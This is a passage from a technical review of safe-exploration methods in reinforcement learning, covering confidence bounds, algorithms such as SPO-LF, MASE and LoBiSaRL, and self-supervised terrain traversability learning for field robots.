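Initial data can include measurements from unsafe ground, which the agent itself may never visit, so they can cover directions in feature space that a safe mission would leave out. If the designers choose where to measure before they see any results, these data also satisfy the independence assumption. But data from a test site help only if features relate to safety in the same way at the destination.

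A large starting area avoids the question of whether another site is similar enough. Inside it, the rover can follow a fixed schedule of visits, so its results do not influence where it measures. But the rover can only learn about features that vary within the area. On a large but uniform plain, the smallest eigenvalue of W would stay close to zero, and the rover would never be allowed to leave.

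### Tighter bounds for the logistic link

SPO-LF's requirement is much stricter than logistic models need. Jun and colleagues, whose interval weights each visit by the actual slope of the link, replace the coverage condition with

φ_τᵀH⁻¹φ_τ ≤ 1 / (d + log(6(2 + k)/δ)) for every visited φ_τ,

where H is the weighted design matrix and k is the number of distinct feature vectors in the data. In effect, no visited cell may still be very uncertain. Because the slope of a logistic link is at most 1/4, meeting the condition takes at least 4d(d + log(6(2 + k)/δ)) visits. For three features and δ = 0.05, this is about 113 if there are only three distinct vectors and about 155 if all are different.

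These numbers are for yes-or-no outcomes, which are noisier than the measurements assumed so far. With such outcomes and weights of length 1, the condition from Li and colleagues would require about 2.4 million visits. The narrower interval requires far fewer, but even 113 is more than the 40 samples in Safety Gym. It also still assumes that the data are fixed in advance, and it covers only one feature vector at a time.

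Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020) removed both restrictions in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*. They start from the observation that where the link is flat, the weights are hard to learn, but errors in them also matter less. A rover that drives only on very safe ground may not be able to tell a score of 4 from a score of 5, but these scores correspond to safety values of 0.98 and 0.99, so the difference hardly matters for that ground. A formula that uses the smallest slope everywhere accounts for the difficulty of learning the weights but not for the reduced effect of errors in them.

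They therefore weight each error by its actual variance σ_τ² and define

H = Σ σ_τ² φ_τφ_τᵀ + λI,

where λ is the strength of a penalty on long weight vectors. For errors no larger than 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

√(ZᵀH⁻¹Z) ≤ √λ/2 + (2/√λ) · ( log(√det H / (λ^(d/2) δ)) + d log 2 ).

This bound is self-normalised, so the agent may choose its data as it goes. Unlike earlier self-normalised bounds converted to the same scale, it does not contain a factor of one over the square root of the smallest variance. The λI term makes H invertible from the start.

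Jun and colleagues work out the interval that follows. It holds for all feature vectors and all times, with a half-width for the score proportional to

S^(3/2) √(d + log(t/δ)) · √(φᵀH⁻¹φ),

where S is a known limit on the length of the weights. For S = 3 and S = 5, S^(3/2) is 5.2 and 11.2, while the factor 1/ξ in SPO-LF's multiplier is 57 and 405. The comparison overstates the gain, since flat parts of the link also make H smaller. Jun's interval, for its part, contains neither S^(3/2) nor the factor of about √d that comes from covering all feature vectors together.

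That dependence on d is a problem when a neural network produces the features, because there may be thousands of them. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) derives a bound that also uses the actual variances, but its size depends on the data the agent has collected rather than explicitly on d. All of these results come from research on bandits, where a bad choice loses some reward. SPO-LF could use such an interval without other changes, since it only needs an upper and a lower bound for each cell, but someone would have to adapt the proofs if the safety measurements were not yes-or-no outcomes.

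A flat link increases the number of samples needed, and no formula can remove this effect entirely. Jun and colleagues construct problems in which any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features to find the best option reliably. With a linear link and the same gap between options, a number proportional to the number of features is enough. They also show that a well-chosen measurement can greatly reduce the number of samples. In one example, two options have scores near r that differ by ε, and telling them apart takes about eʳ/ε² samples. If the agent can also make a measurement whose score is ε, where the link is steep, the main part of the task takes about 1/ε² samples.

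The rover's link function is steepest at a safety of 0.5, where its slope is 0.25. The slope falls to 0.21 at a safety of 0.7 and to 0.02 at 0.98. With a safety threshold of 0.7, the most informative cells the rover may enter are therefore those just above the threshold, but these are also the last cells it can certify.

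## What changes with random transitions, yes-or-no feedback or no known safe start?

SPO-LF requires exact knowledge of where each move will lead, graded safety measurements, and a starting area known to be safe. But a real rover skids, a person supervising it may report only whether a move was safe, and sometimes nobody knows a safe starting area. Several later methods drop one or more of these requirements, though each needs some other knowledge or gives a weaker guarantee.

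Most of these methods measure a safety *cost* c(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state. An action is safe if its cost is at or below a limit b, so a cautious agent uses the upper end of the interval instead of the lower end.

### An emergency stop instead of a way back

MASE, the successor to SPO-LF from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, works in episodes of H steps. For every action in its current state, it computes an estimated cost μ(s, a) and an interval around it with half-width Γ(s, a), then takes only actions with μ + Γ ≤ b. The intervals must contain the true costs for all states and actions at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

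The agent in MASE doesn't need to know where an action leads, because it judges only the action itself. But a random transition, such as a skid, can take it to a state where no action passes the safety test. SafeMDP avoids such states by checking for a way back, which requires known transitions. MASE instead assumes an emergency stop that works in every state and always returns the agent to its starting state. The agent may use it only when no action passes the test.

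To make stops rarer, MASE adds a penalty to the reward of the action that led to the stop:

−p / min Γ(s′, a),

where s′ is the state in which the agent had to stop, the minimum is over the actions there, and p is a constant. If p is 10, a stop costs 20 when the smallest half-width is 0.5 and 200 when it is 0.05. Early in learning, the agent often stops only because its intervals are wide, and a large penalty would teach it to avoid places that may be safe. MASE recalculates the stored penalties as the intervals narrow.

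The penalty leads to the right policy if the best safe policy always stays at least a margin ζ below the limit and every half-width is at most ζ/2. The upper end of an interval is then at most ζ above the true cost, so every action of the best policy passes the test. The penalty also has to outweigh all the reward the agent could collect, which requires

p > ζV_max / (2γᴴ).

With a margin of 0.1, episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, p has to be above 8.7.

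The emergency stop suits a laboratory robot that a person can pick up and carry back, but not a rover in a crater. The paper acknowledges that human help can be too expensive in hazardous places, and leaves for future work an agent that learns to return by itself.

MASE can also enforce a limit on the total cost of each episode by turning it into a per-step limit, b, that changes over time. Without discounting, b is the remaining budget. The Safety Gym test used this version, with a budget of 20. No action can cost more than 1, so every action passes while at least 1 remains, and the agent can take 20 unsafe steps whatever its model predicts. After that, an action passes only if the upper end of its interval is 0 or less, which probably contributed to the many emergency stops in that test.

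### MASE with features and without

The generalised linear version of MASE uses a feature vector φ(s, a) for each state and action. It models both the safety cost and the total future reward after each action as generalised linear models (GLMs). Modelling future reward this way requires a strong assumption. Whenever the agent's estimate of future reward has the form of a GLM plus an uncertainty bonus, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state must also be a GLM in the same features. This assumption restricts the transitions, but it lets the agent learn the value of an action without modelling where it leads.

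The interval has a familiar form:

Γ(s, a) = C_g √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ.

The identity matrix I removes the need for initial data that cover every direction. However, C_g contains an unspecified constant, so a designer can't calculate the interval from the theorem alone. The weights' length also can't exceed 1. With a logistic link, estimated costs then can't fall below 0.27, so no action would pass a cost limit below that value.

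If the assumptions hold, this version stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. After an initial learning period, its total shortfall in reward over the next n episodes grows no faster than H√(d³n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features.

The second version, for environments where good features are hard to find, estimates the safety cost with a GP over states and actions. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise the penalised reward. The theorem for this version covers an ordinary GP, so it doesn't directly cover the Safety Gym experiment, which used a deep GP, where the output of one GP is passed to the next.

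### A way back despite skidding

Shinde and colleagues kept the requirement that the robot have a way back and adapted it to random transitions. Their method, S.S. Explorer, uses a GP over the robot's position. On a grid, it begins with the cells that look safe according to the GP and a Lipschitz rule. It keeps a cell only if some action there has no chance of leaving these cells and some chance of getting closer to the previous safe set. It then removes every cell from which the robot could skid to a cell without such a way back, and repeats this until nothing changes.

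A rover driving north along a ridge might slide one cell east 10% of the time. The method rejects the move if there is a crater to the east, even though the most likely result is safe, but allows it if the ground there is firm and has its own way back. The return may take several attempts, but if each succeeds half the time, the chance of failing ten times in a row is only 0.1%. Every cell where the rover might land on the way to a new target must also be safe and have a way back.

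S.S. Explorer assumes known transition probabilities, although the return check uses only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. It also needs a starting set of states in which the robot can always find a safe action.

In continuous space, Shinde and colleagues assume that the landing position follows a normal distribution. This gives every position a nonzero chance of occurring, so requiring zero chance of leaving the safe area would rule out almost every move. They drop the return check and combine the GP's predictions over all landing positions into a single mean and standard deviation. A move passes if the mean plus β standard deviations is within the limit.

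A move with a rare but severe hazard can pass this test. Suppose a move causes an accident 1% of the time. If an accident is scored as 1 and no accident as 0, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. With β = 2, the upper end is 0.21, which is below a limit of 0.6. A robot that made 100 such moves would have a 63% chance of at least one accident.

The robot could also cross unsafe ground between two safe positions. To account for this, Shinde and colleagues tighten the limit by L·d_max/2, where d_max is the longest step the robot can take, because the cost can rise for at most half the step before it has to fall again.

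They suggest that a robot that gets stuck should repeatedly multiply β by 0.99 until new ground qualifies or β reaches a set minimum. Reducing β from 2 to 1 takes 69 such steps. Under the GP model, this raises the chance that a cost exceeds the upper end of its predicted range from about 2% to 16%. In the simulations described earlier, allowing for skidding greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

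### Learning from yes or no

A person watching a robot can usually say whether a move was safe, but not whether its safety was 0.6 or 0.7. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, developed a method called LoBiSaRL for this kind of feedback. It also handles random transitions with unknown probabilities. The probability that an action is safe follows a logistic model:

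P(safe) = μ(φ(s, a)ᵀw).

Yes-or-no answers give less warning than graded measurements. A rover that measures safety values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on ever steeper slopes can tell that it is approaching a limit, but it couldn't tell this from three answers of "safe". An agent that has received only "safe" answers also can't fit the model if one of the features is a constant 1. The maximum-likelihood equation then requires the gaps between answers and predictions to add up to zero, but if every answer is 1 (safe) and every prediction is below 1, all the gaps are positive. The initial data therefore have to include some unsafe actions.

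With random transitions, an action can be safe in itself and still lead to a state with no safe action. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula One driver has no safe option. They therefore require that, at every time t, the agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying safe until the episode ends at time T.

To look that far ahead, they assume a known *conservative policy*, such as driving slowly at constant speed, that moves the agent at most a distance d̄ per step. They also assume that the feature map is Lipschitz continuous. For two states in which the agent takes the same action, this gives

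|score(s) − score(s′)| ≤ √m · L_φ · d(s, s′),

where m is the number of features and L_φ limits how fast they change with distance. The spatial smoothness that SPO-LF had removed is back, this time as an assumption about the features.

An action is acceptable if

ℓ(s, a) − A(T − t) − Bx ≥ z.

Here ℓ is a lower limit on the current score, A is the most the score can fall in one step under the conservative policy, x measures how far the action departs from that policy, B is a constant, and z is the minimum score. ℓ is the higher of two values. One comes from the GLM interval that SPO-LF also uses, with the same gap in its proof. The other comes from applying the Lipschitz rule from the starting state and is useful when data are scarce.

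A ledge is a problem here too. If a flat, dark cell with features (0.8, 0) lies next to a steep, bright one with features (0, 0.6), L_φ has to be at least 1 per cell. The weights have a length of at most √m, so with two features the score can change by up to 1.41 per cell, which is also the highest score the model allows. If the rover may slide one cell per step under the conservative policy, looking just one step ahead means allowing for a change as large as that highest score. If it can stand still without sliding, d̄ and A are zero and the problem disappears.

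Long episodes also demand very high scores. To stay safe for 50 steps with probability 95%, each action has to be safe with probability of about 99.9%, which corresponds to a score of 6.9. A model with scores of at most √m can reach this only if it has at least 48 features. (The published formula for δ uses 1 − μ(z) where this calculation needs μ(z), evidently a misprint.)

Wachi and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 cells, with episodes of 50 steps. The agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. They scaled the rewards so that an agent without safety rules scored 1:

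| Agent | Reward | Average unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |
| Judges only the next action, as SPO-LF does | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| No safety rules | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Random | 0.32 | 23.2 |

Comparing the first two agents shows how much looking ahead helps when moves are unreliable. The conditions were favourable, because the grids' safety followed a GLM and all methods started with ten samples.

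### Linear models with known safe actions

Some theoretical work studies how much reward an agent gives up by obeying a per-step limit from the start, using *regret*, the total difference in reward between the best safe policy and the agent's policies over K episodes. If regret grows like √K, the average regret per episode falls to a tenth as K rises from 100 to 10,000.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) considers environments in which both states and actions can be unsafe. Safety is a weighted sum of features that depend jointly on the state, the action and the next state. The paper's algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards. It estimates which states are safe at the last step, then which actions at the step before lead only to those states, and so on to the start.

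The agent has to know in advance one safe policy and every state that policy can lead to. It also has to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. Shi and colleagues explain that if its list of possible next states is incomplete, the agent could land in an unsafe state it had not considered. If the list includes an unsafe state that can't occur, the agent may avoid the best action forever.

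Up to logarithmic factors, LSVI-NEW's regret is at most of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, where Δ is a parameter related to safety. Every algorithm has regret of at least order dH√K in some environment. The authors call LSVI-NEW near-optimal because both bounds grow as √K. But with five features (d = 5), 15 steps (H = 15) and Δ = 1, the upper bound is about 500 times the lower bound.

A *linear MDP* with a separate feature for each combination of state and action can describe any finite set of transitions, including ones with no route to an unsafe state. Shi and colleagues' reason for choosing a less common transition model therefore does not apply to all linear MDPs. In their view, every state in a linear MDP eventually leads to every other, so no agent could avoid the unsafe ones.

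### Why the shape of the feature set matters

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* uses the linear MDP but assumes that the agent knows a zero-cost action in every state. That assumption rules out situations like the car in front of the wall. The agent measures every other action by how much its features differ from those of the safe action.

Earlier work by Amani and colleagues (2021) also required the set of available actions to be *star-convex*. This means that mixing the features of any available action with those of the safe action, in any proportion, gives the features of an available action. A throttle that can be set to any position meets this requirement.

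Star-convexity lets the agent approach an uncertain action gradually. If the cost limit is 0.3, an action with a true cost of 0.3 and an interval half-width of 0.1 may have an upper end as high as 0.5, which is over the limit. But an action 60% of the way from the safe action to this one has an upper end of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent may take it. Its features differ from the safe action's in the same direction, so measuring its cost also narrows the interval for the original action.

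A car joining traffic may not have this option. It can merge slowly behind an oncoming vehicle or quickly in front of it, but a medium speed would cause a collision. The features of the available actions form two separate groups, and the car can't get from one to the other in small steps.

Such a gap also makes the agent's plans unstable. For example, suppose actions are numbers from 0 to 1, higher numbers bring more reward, and the agent considers everything up to 0.67 safe. If there is no gap and new data lower this limit to 0.66, the best allowed action hardly changes. But if no actions exist between 1/3 and 2/3, it drops from 0.67 to 0.33.

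This matters for the proof because the same data determine both the safe actions and the estimates of future reward, so the error bound must hold for every value function the agent might end up with. The usual approach is to list enough functions that every possible value function is close to one of them, then apply a union bound. With a gap, the jump can occur at a different estimate in each state, so the list needs at least as many functions as there are states, which is infinitely many in a continuous space. The 2021 proof did not account for the safe set changing with the data. For star-convex action sets, the correction adds only a factor of √log(1/b), about 2 when the limit b is 0.01.

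For other shapes, the 2025 paper proposes NCS-LSVI, an algorithm that begins with random actions very close to the known safe one. These actions can't break the limit, because a small change in features changes the cost only slightly. Once the agent has learned the safety weights well enough that small changes in its estimates no longer cause large jumps, it begins normal exploration. The available actions still have to include a small region of radius ε around the safe one and have no gaps where the cost is within ι below the limit.

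The proof requires a first phase of at least 8 million episodes with five features, a limit of 0.3 and both ε and ι at 0.1. In a simulated merging task, 2,000 episodes were enough for the average loss to keep falling, and the car never violated its safety constraint. That constraint covered only staying in lane, because a separate, previously trained module blocked actions that would cause a collision.

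### Starting without a known safe action

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume only that every state has some safe action, without telling the agent which one it is. The agent has to find out by trying, so it can't avoid all violations. The guarantee instead limits their total size:

Σ max(c(s, a), 0),

where the sum covers all steps of all episodes and a positive cost is a violation. Safe steps can't compensate for unsafe ones. If the cost alternates between +1 and −1 over 100 steps, the ordinary sum is zero, but this one is 50.

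Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, is optimistic about safety as well as reward. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − Z · max(ĉ(s, a), 0),

where Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward and ĉ is the lower end of the cost interval. An action that might be safe gets no penalty, so the agent tries it, whereas SPO-LF would wait for more data. The penalty Z applies only to actions that look unsafe even on the most favourable estimate. It increases with each observed violation and is at least k in episode k. Wei and colleagues argue that trying doubtful actions early makes later episodes safer.

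With a linear cost, the total violation is at most of order H√(dK), up to logarithmic factors, so the average per episode shrinks but the total may keep growing. Wei and colleagues also prove that in some environments every algorithm has an expected violation of order √(HK). The method is therefore unsuitable for a rover that can't survive a mistake, but it suits tasks in which a violation does limited damage and the agent can start again.

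The bound can be very loose. Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, using 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. Each of the 400 combinations of state and action had its own feature. Ignoring constants and logarithms, H√(dK) is about 9,500, so the bound would allow violations in almost two-thirds of the 15,000 steps. The agent did much better in practice, earning about as much reward as an agent without safety rules while behaving far more safely. But the separate features meant it had to learn about each combination individually, so the test does not show whether features help an agent judge places it has not visited.

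### Where the features come from

Most of these methods take the feature map as given, while SPO-LF collects features as places come into view. LSVI-NEW differs most from SPO-LF because its backward calculation needs features for transitions far from the agent. LSVI-AE and NCS-LSVI need features only for the actions available in states the agent has reached. A rover could get these from its camera by using the appearance of the ground to the north as the features of driving north. The theory would still require the same action in the same place to have the same features every time, but a camera image changes with light and viewing angle.

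| Method | What must be known beforehand | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold | Source of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO-LF | Where each move leads, a safe start, varied initial data | Safe at every step with high probability | Sensors, from a distance |
| MASE with a GLM | An emergency stop that works everywhere | Safe at every step with high probability, near-optimal reward after a learning period | Given in advance |
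| MASE with a GP | An emergency stop that works everywhere, a kernel | Safe at every step with high probability | None; uses state and action directly |
| S.S. Explorer on a grid | Transition probabilities, a Lipschitz constant, a safe start | Safe with a way back, with high probability | None; uses position |
| S.S. Explorer in continuous space | Normally distributed transitions, a safe start | A safety check before each move, but no guaranteed way back | None; uses position, or position relative to objects |
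| LoBiSaRL | A conservative policy, how fast features change with distance | Safe until the end of the episode with high probability | Given in advance |
| LSVI-NEW | A safe policy and the states it leads to, the possible results of every action | Safe at every step, regret of order √K | Given in advance, for whole transitions |
| NCS-LSVI | A zero-cost action in every state, no gaps near that action or the limit | Safe at every step with high probability, regret of order √K | Given in advance |
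| LSVI-AE | That every state has a safe action, but not which one | Total violation of order H√(dK) | Given in advance |

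## How do field robots learn which ground is safe from what they have driven over?

Wachi and colleagues tested SPO-LF in simulation, where useful features were easy to supply. An outdoor robot gets camera images and laser scans, and nobody can specify in advance which pixels show loose sand. The robot can learn this from its own driving. It measures how the ground responds under its wheels or feet, then learns to recognise similar ground in its images. Researchers call this *self-supervised* learning because the labels come from the robot's sensors, not people.

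The idea is about twenty years old. Angelova and colleagues taught a planetary rover to predict from images how much its wheels would slip on the ground ahead. Stanford's winning car in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars, used a method by Dahlkamp and colleagues. Its lasers found drivable ground close to the car, and its software searched the camera image for ground that looked the same farther away. *A Survey of Traversability Estimation for Mobile Robots* (2022) describes another early case, a four-wheeled rover on Mars-like terrain that used short-range data to train a classifier for distant ground.

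### From a drive to a map

The robot first needs a number for how well it crossed each patch. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, used wheel slip, which the Perseverance rover recorded over 45 kilometres of driving:

S = ‖p_wheel − p_camera‖ / d_wheel.

Here p_wheel is the rover's position according to its wheel rotations, p_camera is its position according to its cameras, and d_wheel is the distance its wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn far enough to move the rover 1 metre but it advances only 0.8 metres, the slip is 0.2.

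Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, built a system called COTRATE that shows the whole process. They used it on two robots, the four-legged Spot and the four-wheeled Husky:

1. The robot drives and records images, laser scans and proprioception, such as joint positions, motor currents and vibration.
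2. A small neural network compresses each short stretch of proprioception into a list of 16 numbers, P. The traversability score is the cosine similarity between P and the average list from five minutes on smooth asphalt, so ground that feels like asphalt scores close to 1.
3. From its own motion and the camera's calibration, the robot works out where its path lies in the images. It attaches the scores to those pixels and spreads them to pixels that look almost the same.
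4. A second network learns to predict the score from the image alone.
5. The robot transfers its predictions for the ground ahead to a map, and a planner searches the map for the cheapest route.

The third step pairs the ground's appearance from a distance with what the robot measured while driving over it. In SPO-LF, the appearance corresponds to the feature vector φ and the measurement to y.

In the last step, a stretch of length ℓ with traversability T costs

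ℓ · (1 + w(1 − T)),

where w sets how much the planner cares about the ground. With w = 4, ten metres of ground with T = 0.5 cost 30, so the planner prefers a 25-metre detour over ground with T = 1.

Hindel and colleagues compared their learned score with simpler ones on the same test area. Spot's planned routes had an average effort of 3.28 when they trained the image model on COTRATE's score, compared with 6.53 for vibration, 6.18 for traction and 7.98 for raw motor torque. They calculated effort by multiplying the distance on each type of terrain by the average motor current there, so the result is about energy use, not accidents.

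COTRATE learns while the robot is working, and a neural network that trains only on new ground tends to lose what it learned about old ground. SPO-LF avoids this problem by refitting its weights to all past visits. Storing every image would take too much memory, so COTRATE keeps 200 feature vectors and regularly checks that its outputs for them have not changed. It picks vectors that are as far apart as possible so that this small set spans the whole range of terrain.

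Using the stored features raised the average overlap between predicted and true terrain regions on the test map (their intersection divided by their union, or IoU) from 10% to 37%, and a further change to the training raised it to 39%. In the final system, storing 20 vectors gave 31% and storing 2,000 gave 32%. Hindel and colleagues suggest that too many old examples distract the network from new terrain.

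### Features that a network has learned

The image models in these systems usually start from a large network that someone else has trained on ordinary pictures. *FLINT* is a convenient example because Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) trained only a small part of the model themselves.

Bonilla and colleagues' system divides each image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. A pretrained network called DINOv3 turns each patch into 384 numbers. They left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a small second network, with 197,633 weights, which combines the 384 numbers into 512 new ones and uses those to estimate the probability that the patch is passable.

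The last step of this add-on is a generalised linear model with a logistic link and 512 features. But training changes the features along with the weights, so a design matrix W built from earlier features does not describe the current ones, and SPO-LF's confidence interval no longer applies. Fixing the features would not help much, because with 384 fixed features and 100,000 measurements, the multiplier of the self-normalised interval would be about 69 in units of σ/ξ, compared with 7.9 for five features and 400 steps.

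None of these field systems comes with a proof that the robot stays safe. Most pass their scores to a planner that looks for a route to a given goal, rather than using reinforcement learning. Unlike SAEGT, which chooses where to measure next, these systems learn from whatever ground the robot crosses on its way.

The planner can also send the robot across bad ground, which SPO-LF's rules forbid. In COTRATE's formula with w = 4, a metre of the worst possible ground counts as much as five metres of the best. So the planner will send the robot across ten metres of the worst ground to avoid a detour of more than 50 metres, unless another part of the system marks the place as an obstacle.

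### Labels only from ground the robot chose

A robot that avoids risky ground collects very little data about failure. Perseverance rarely slipped badly, because human drivers and its onboard planner kept it away from places where it might slip. If every label in the data is "passable", a model that predicts "passable" everywhere fits the data perfectly. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) says that the lack of labels for impassable ground leads to over-confident predictions. In field trials for *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a self-supervised system called WayFASTER treated a log as traversable.

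Early robots could sometimes risk failure. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023) describes a wheeled robot that used its bumper to collect examples of obstacles. A rover that can't survive a fall needs another way to get examples of unsafe ground.

Chiu and colleagues changed the question they asked of the data. With so few large slips, a model could not learn to predict the exact amount well, so they trained it to rank patches by which slipped more. They added rocks and sand ripples that the rover had avoided as examples of bad ground. The model then predicts three quantiles of slip, and the cost of a patch is

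max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀).

Suppose a patch of sand has a median predicted slip of 0.3, with the middle 80% of the predicted distribution between 0.2 and 0.45. Its cost is 0.3. A boulder with a median of 0.05 and a range from 0 to 0.5 gets a cost of 0.5 because the prediction is so uncertain. On held-out data from Mars, the model reached an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.816 for the best competitor. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random good example above a random bad one. The formula protects the rover only if the model predicts a wide range on unfamiliar ground, which the training does not guarantee.

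### What to do with undriven ground

The simplest remedy is to label everything outside the wheel tracks as impassable, but much of that ground is fine. Bonilla and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They trained three models on the same recordings of an all-terrain vehicle (ATV), with different labels:

- One took the wheel tracks as passable and sampled examples of impassable ground from outside them.
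- Another used SAM3, a network that outlines objects and surfaces. If the tracks covered at least 5% of a surface, the whole surface counted as passable. Only the sky counted as impassable, and everything else stayed unlabelled.
- The third spread the labels through clusters of similar-looking patches, which a network called STEGO produced.

A fourth model learned from 2,952 human-labelled images. Each model then guided a Husky for about 1.1 kilometres on the same route and day, with the same planner. RELLIS-3D, in the last column, is a public dataset of human-labelled off-road images.

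| Training labels | Autonomous driving | Interventions | AUROC on RELLIS-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel tracks only | 87.5% | 8 | 0.639 |
| Whole surfaces (SAM3) | 99.0% | 3 | 0.956 |
| Similar-looking clusters (STEGO) | 97.7% | 3 | 0.948 |
| Human labels | 96.3% | 7 | 0.985 |

Labelling only the tracks was clearly the worst choice, both in the field and on the stored images. Bonilla and colleagues attribute this to the narrow band of ground labelled passable. Wrongly labelling ground beside the tracks as impassable may have hurt performance just as much, and the comparison does not isolate either effect.

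The evidence that self-supervised labels beat human ones is weaker. If the SAM3 model and the human-labelled model had the same true rate of interventions, ten interventions would split 3 to 7 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The human-labelled model also performed best on RELLIS-3D.

Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, treated undriven ground as unknown and corrected for it mathematically. Let R_P⁻ be the average penalty a model would receive on driven ground if that ground were impassable, and R_U⁻ the same average on unlabelled ground. If a share π of the unlabelled ground is really passable, then the impassable part contributes

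R_U⁻ − πR_P⁻.

For example, if R_U⁻ is 1.0, R_P⁻ is 2.0 and π is 0.4, the impassable ground accounts for 0.2 of the penalty. Training can therefore reduce the model's mistakes on impassable ground without any labels for it. The calculation assumes that driven ground is typical of all passable ground, which is doubtful because drivers prefer easy ground.

Viswanath and colleagues trained their model on satellite images, aerial laser scans and 1,130 kilometres of human driving, along with weak hints from slope and sudden changes in height. On seven routes at two sites, a robot using the resulting map needed about 85% fewer interventions than one using only its short-range planner. Much of this gain probably came from seeing the terrain from above, so the result does not show how well the correction itself works.

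### Negative labels without driving there

A laser scanner can find some hazards before the robot reaches them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework*, compare the height step and slope at each laser point with the ground the robot has driven over. In their urban and campus tests they used only the step, and the score was

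exp(−max(0, g − b)/c).

Here g is the step at the point, b is the 80th percentile of the steps the robot has crossed, and c is 0.05. A point counts as impassable if its score is below 0.1, which means its step exceeds b by about 12 centimetres or more. The rule adapts to the vehicle because b is higher for a robot that regularly climbs kerbs.

A segmentation network uses these points, together with points on safe ground, to draw the boundary of the passable area. On RELLIS-3D, the resulting labels overlapped human labels with an IoU of 88%, compared with 80% for two earlier labelling methods. A network trained on them wrongly marked 1.6% of impassable ground as passable, compared with 3.9% for V-STRONG, an earlier method that spreads labels from wheel tracks and treats the remaining ground as negative. A version of Fang and colleagues' network without laser input had an error rate of only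 2.2%, so better labels probably explain much of the improvement.

Fang and colleagues point out that rules based on shape can miss flat hazards such as puddles and snowfields. Such rules can also mistake passable vegetation for obstacles. In the field trial with the log, a method based on geometry alone treated the surrounding grass and bushes as impassable and found no route.

In *SyNeT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) created the missing examples by using an image generator to paint obstacles into 20% of the training images, such as rocks, logs and tree stumps in off-road scenes. With these images added to its training, V-STRONG marked 8.3% of impassable ground as passable, down from 9.7%. On test images that also contained painted obstacles, the share fell from 13.3% to 9.7%. Badly drawn obstacles worked about as well as realistic ones.

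The second result may overstate the benefit because the same process painted the obstacles used in training and in the tests. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy only on stored images and did not test the predictions by having a robot drive with them. Their starting error for V-STRONG is more than twice the one Fang and colleagues found on other images from RELLIS-3D, so we cannot tell from the two papers' results which remedy works better. Painted obstacles can train a model to recognize logs but not soft sand, because the image generator has no information about which sand is soft.

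### Learning from where an expert did not go

An expert driver's route also provides information about the ground the driver did not drive over. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers costs from behaviour, to about four hours of expert ATV driving. For each stretch of driving, a planner finds the lowest-cost route to the same goal under the current cost map. Training then lowers the cost of the cells the expert crossed and raises the cost of the cells the planner crossed, so the changes cancel out where the two routes overlap.

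This assigns high costs to places on the planner's route that the expert avoided. It works only to the extent that the expert's choices reflect the condition of the ground. If the expert takes the left fork out of habit, for example, the right fork will look worse than it is.

TravSUITE also fills in parts of the map that the robot cannot see yet. Its network is trained to take the map from one moment in a drive and predict the map the robot had built by the end. This made its planned routes more like the expert's. A measure of the distance between the two fell from 1.77 to 1.39 at one test site and from 1.54 to 1.40 at another. But this is riskier than SPO-LF's approach, which never certifies a cell without seeing it.

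To allow for wrong guesses, the network predicts a distribution of costs for each cell. The planner can then use the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst part of the distribution. Suppose a cell has a 90% chance of a cost of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.19, but its average cost over the worst fifth of outcomes is 0.55. A planner that minimizes expected cost would choose this cell over one whose cost is certain to be 0.3, while a planner that minimizes this CVaR would choose the 0.3 cell.

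The ATV becomes more cautious when it drives fast and less cautious when it makes little progress. Shinde and colleagues similarly suggested lowering β step by step when a robot is stuck. In both cases the robot takes more risk to get moving, although the ground is no safer.

Triest and colleagues tested four versions on a snowy course of 1.4 kilometres:

| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
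|---|---|---|---|
| No filled-in map | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Filled-in map | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Filled-in map and CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Filled-in map, hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |

The version with CVaR was the only one without a collision. It steered around traffic cones, which did not appear in its training data. The numbers are too small to rank the versions reliably, and the hand-designed formula needed no more interventions than the CVaR version and was faster. The paper's abstract claims 80% fewer navigation errors, but interventions fell from four to one, which is a 75% reduction. Getting 80% requires counting the collision twice.

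### Collecting falls in a simulator

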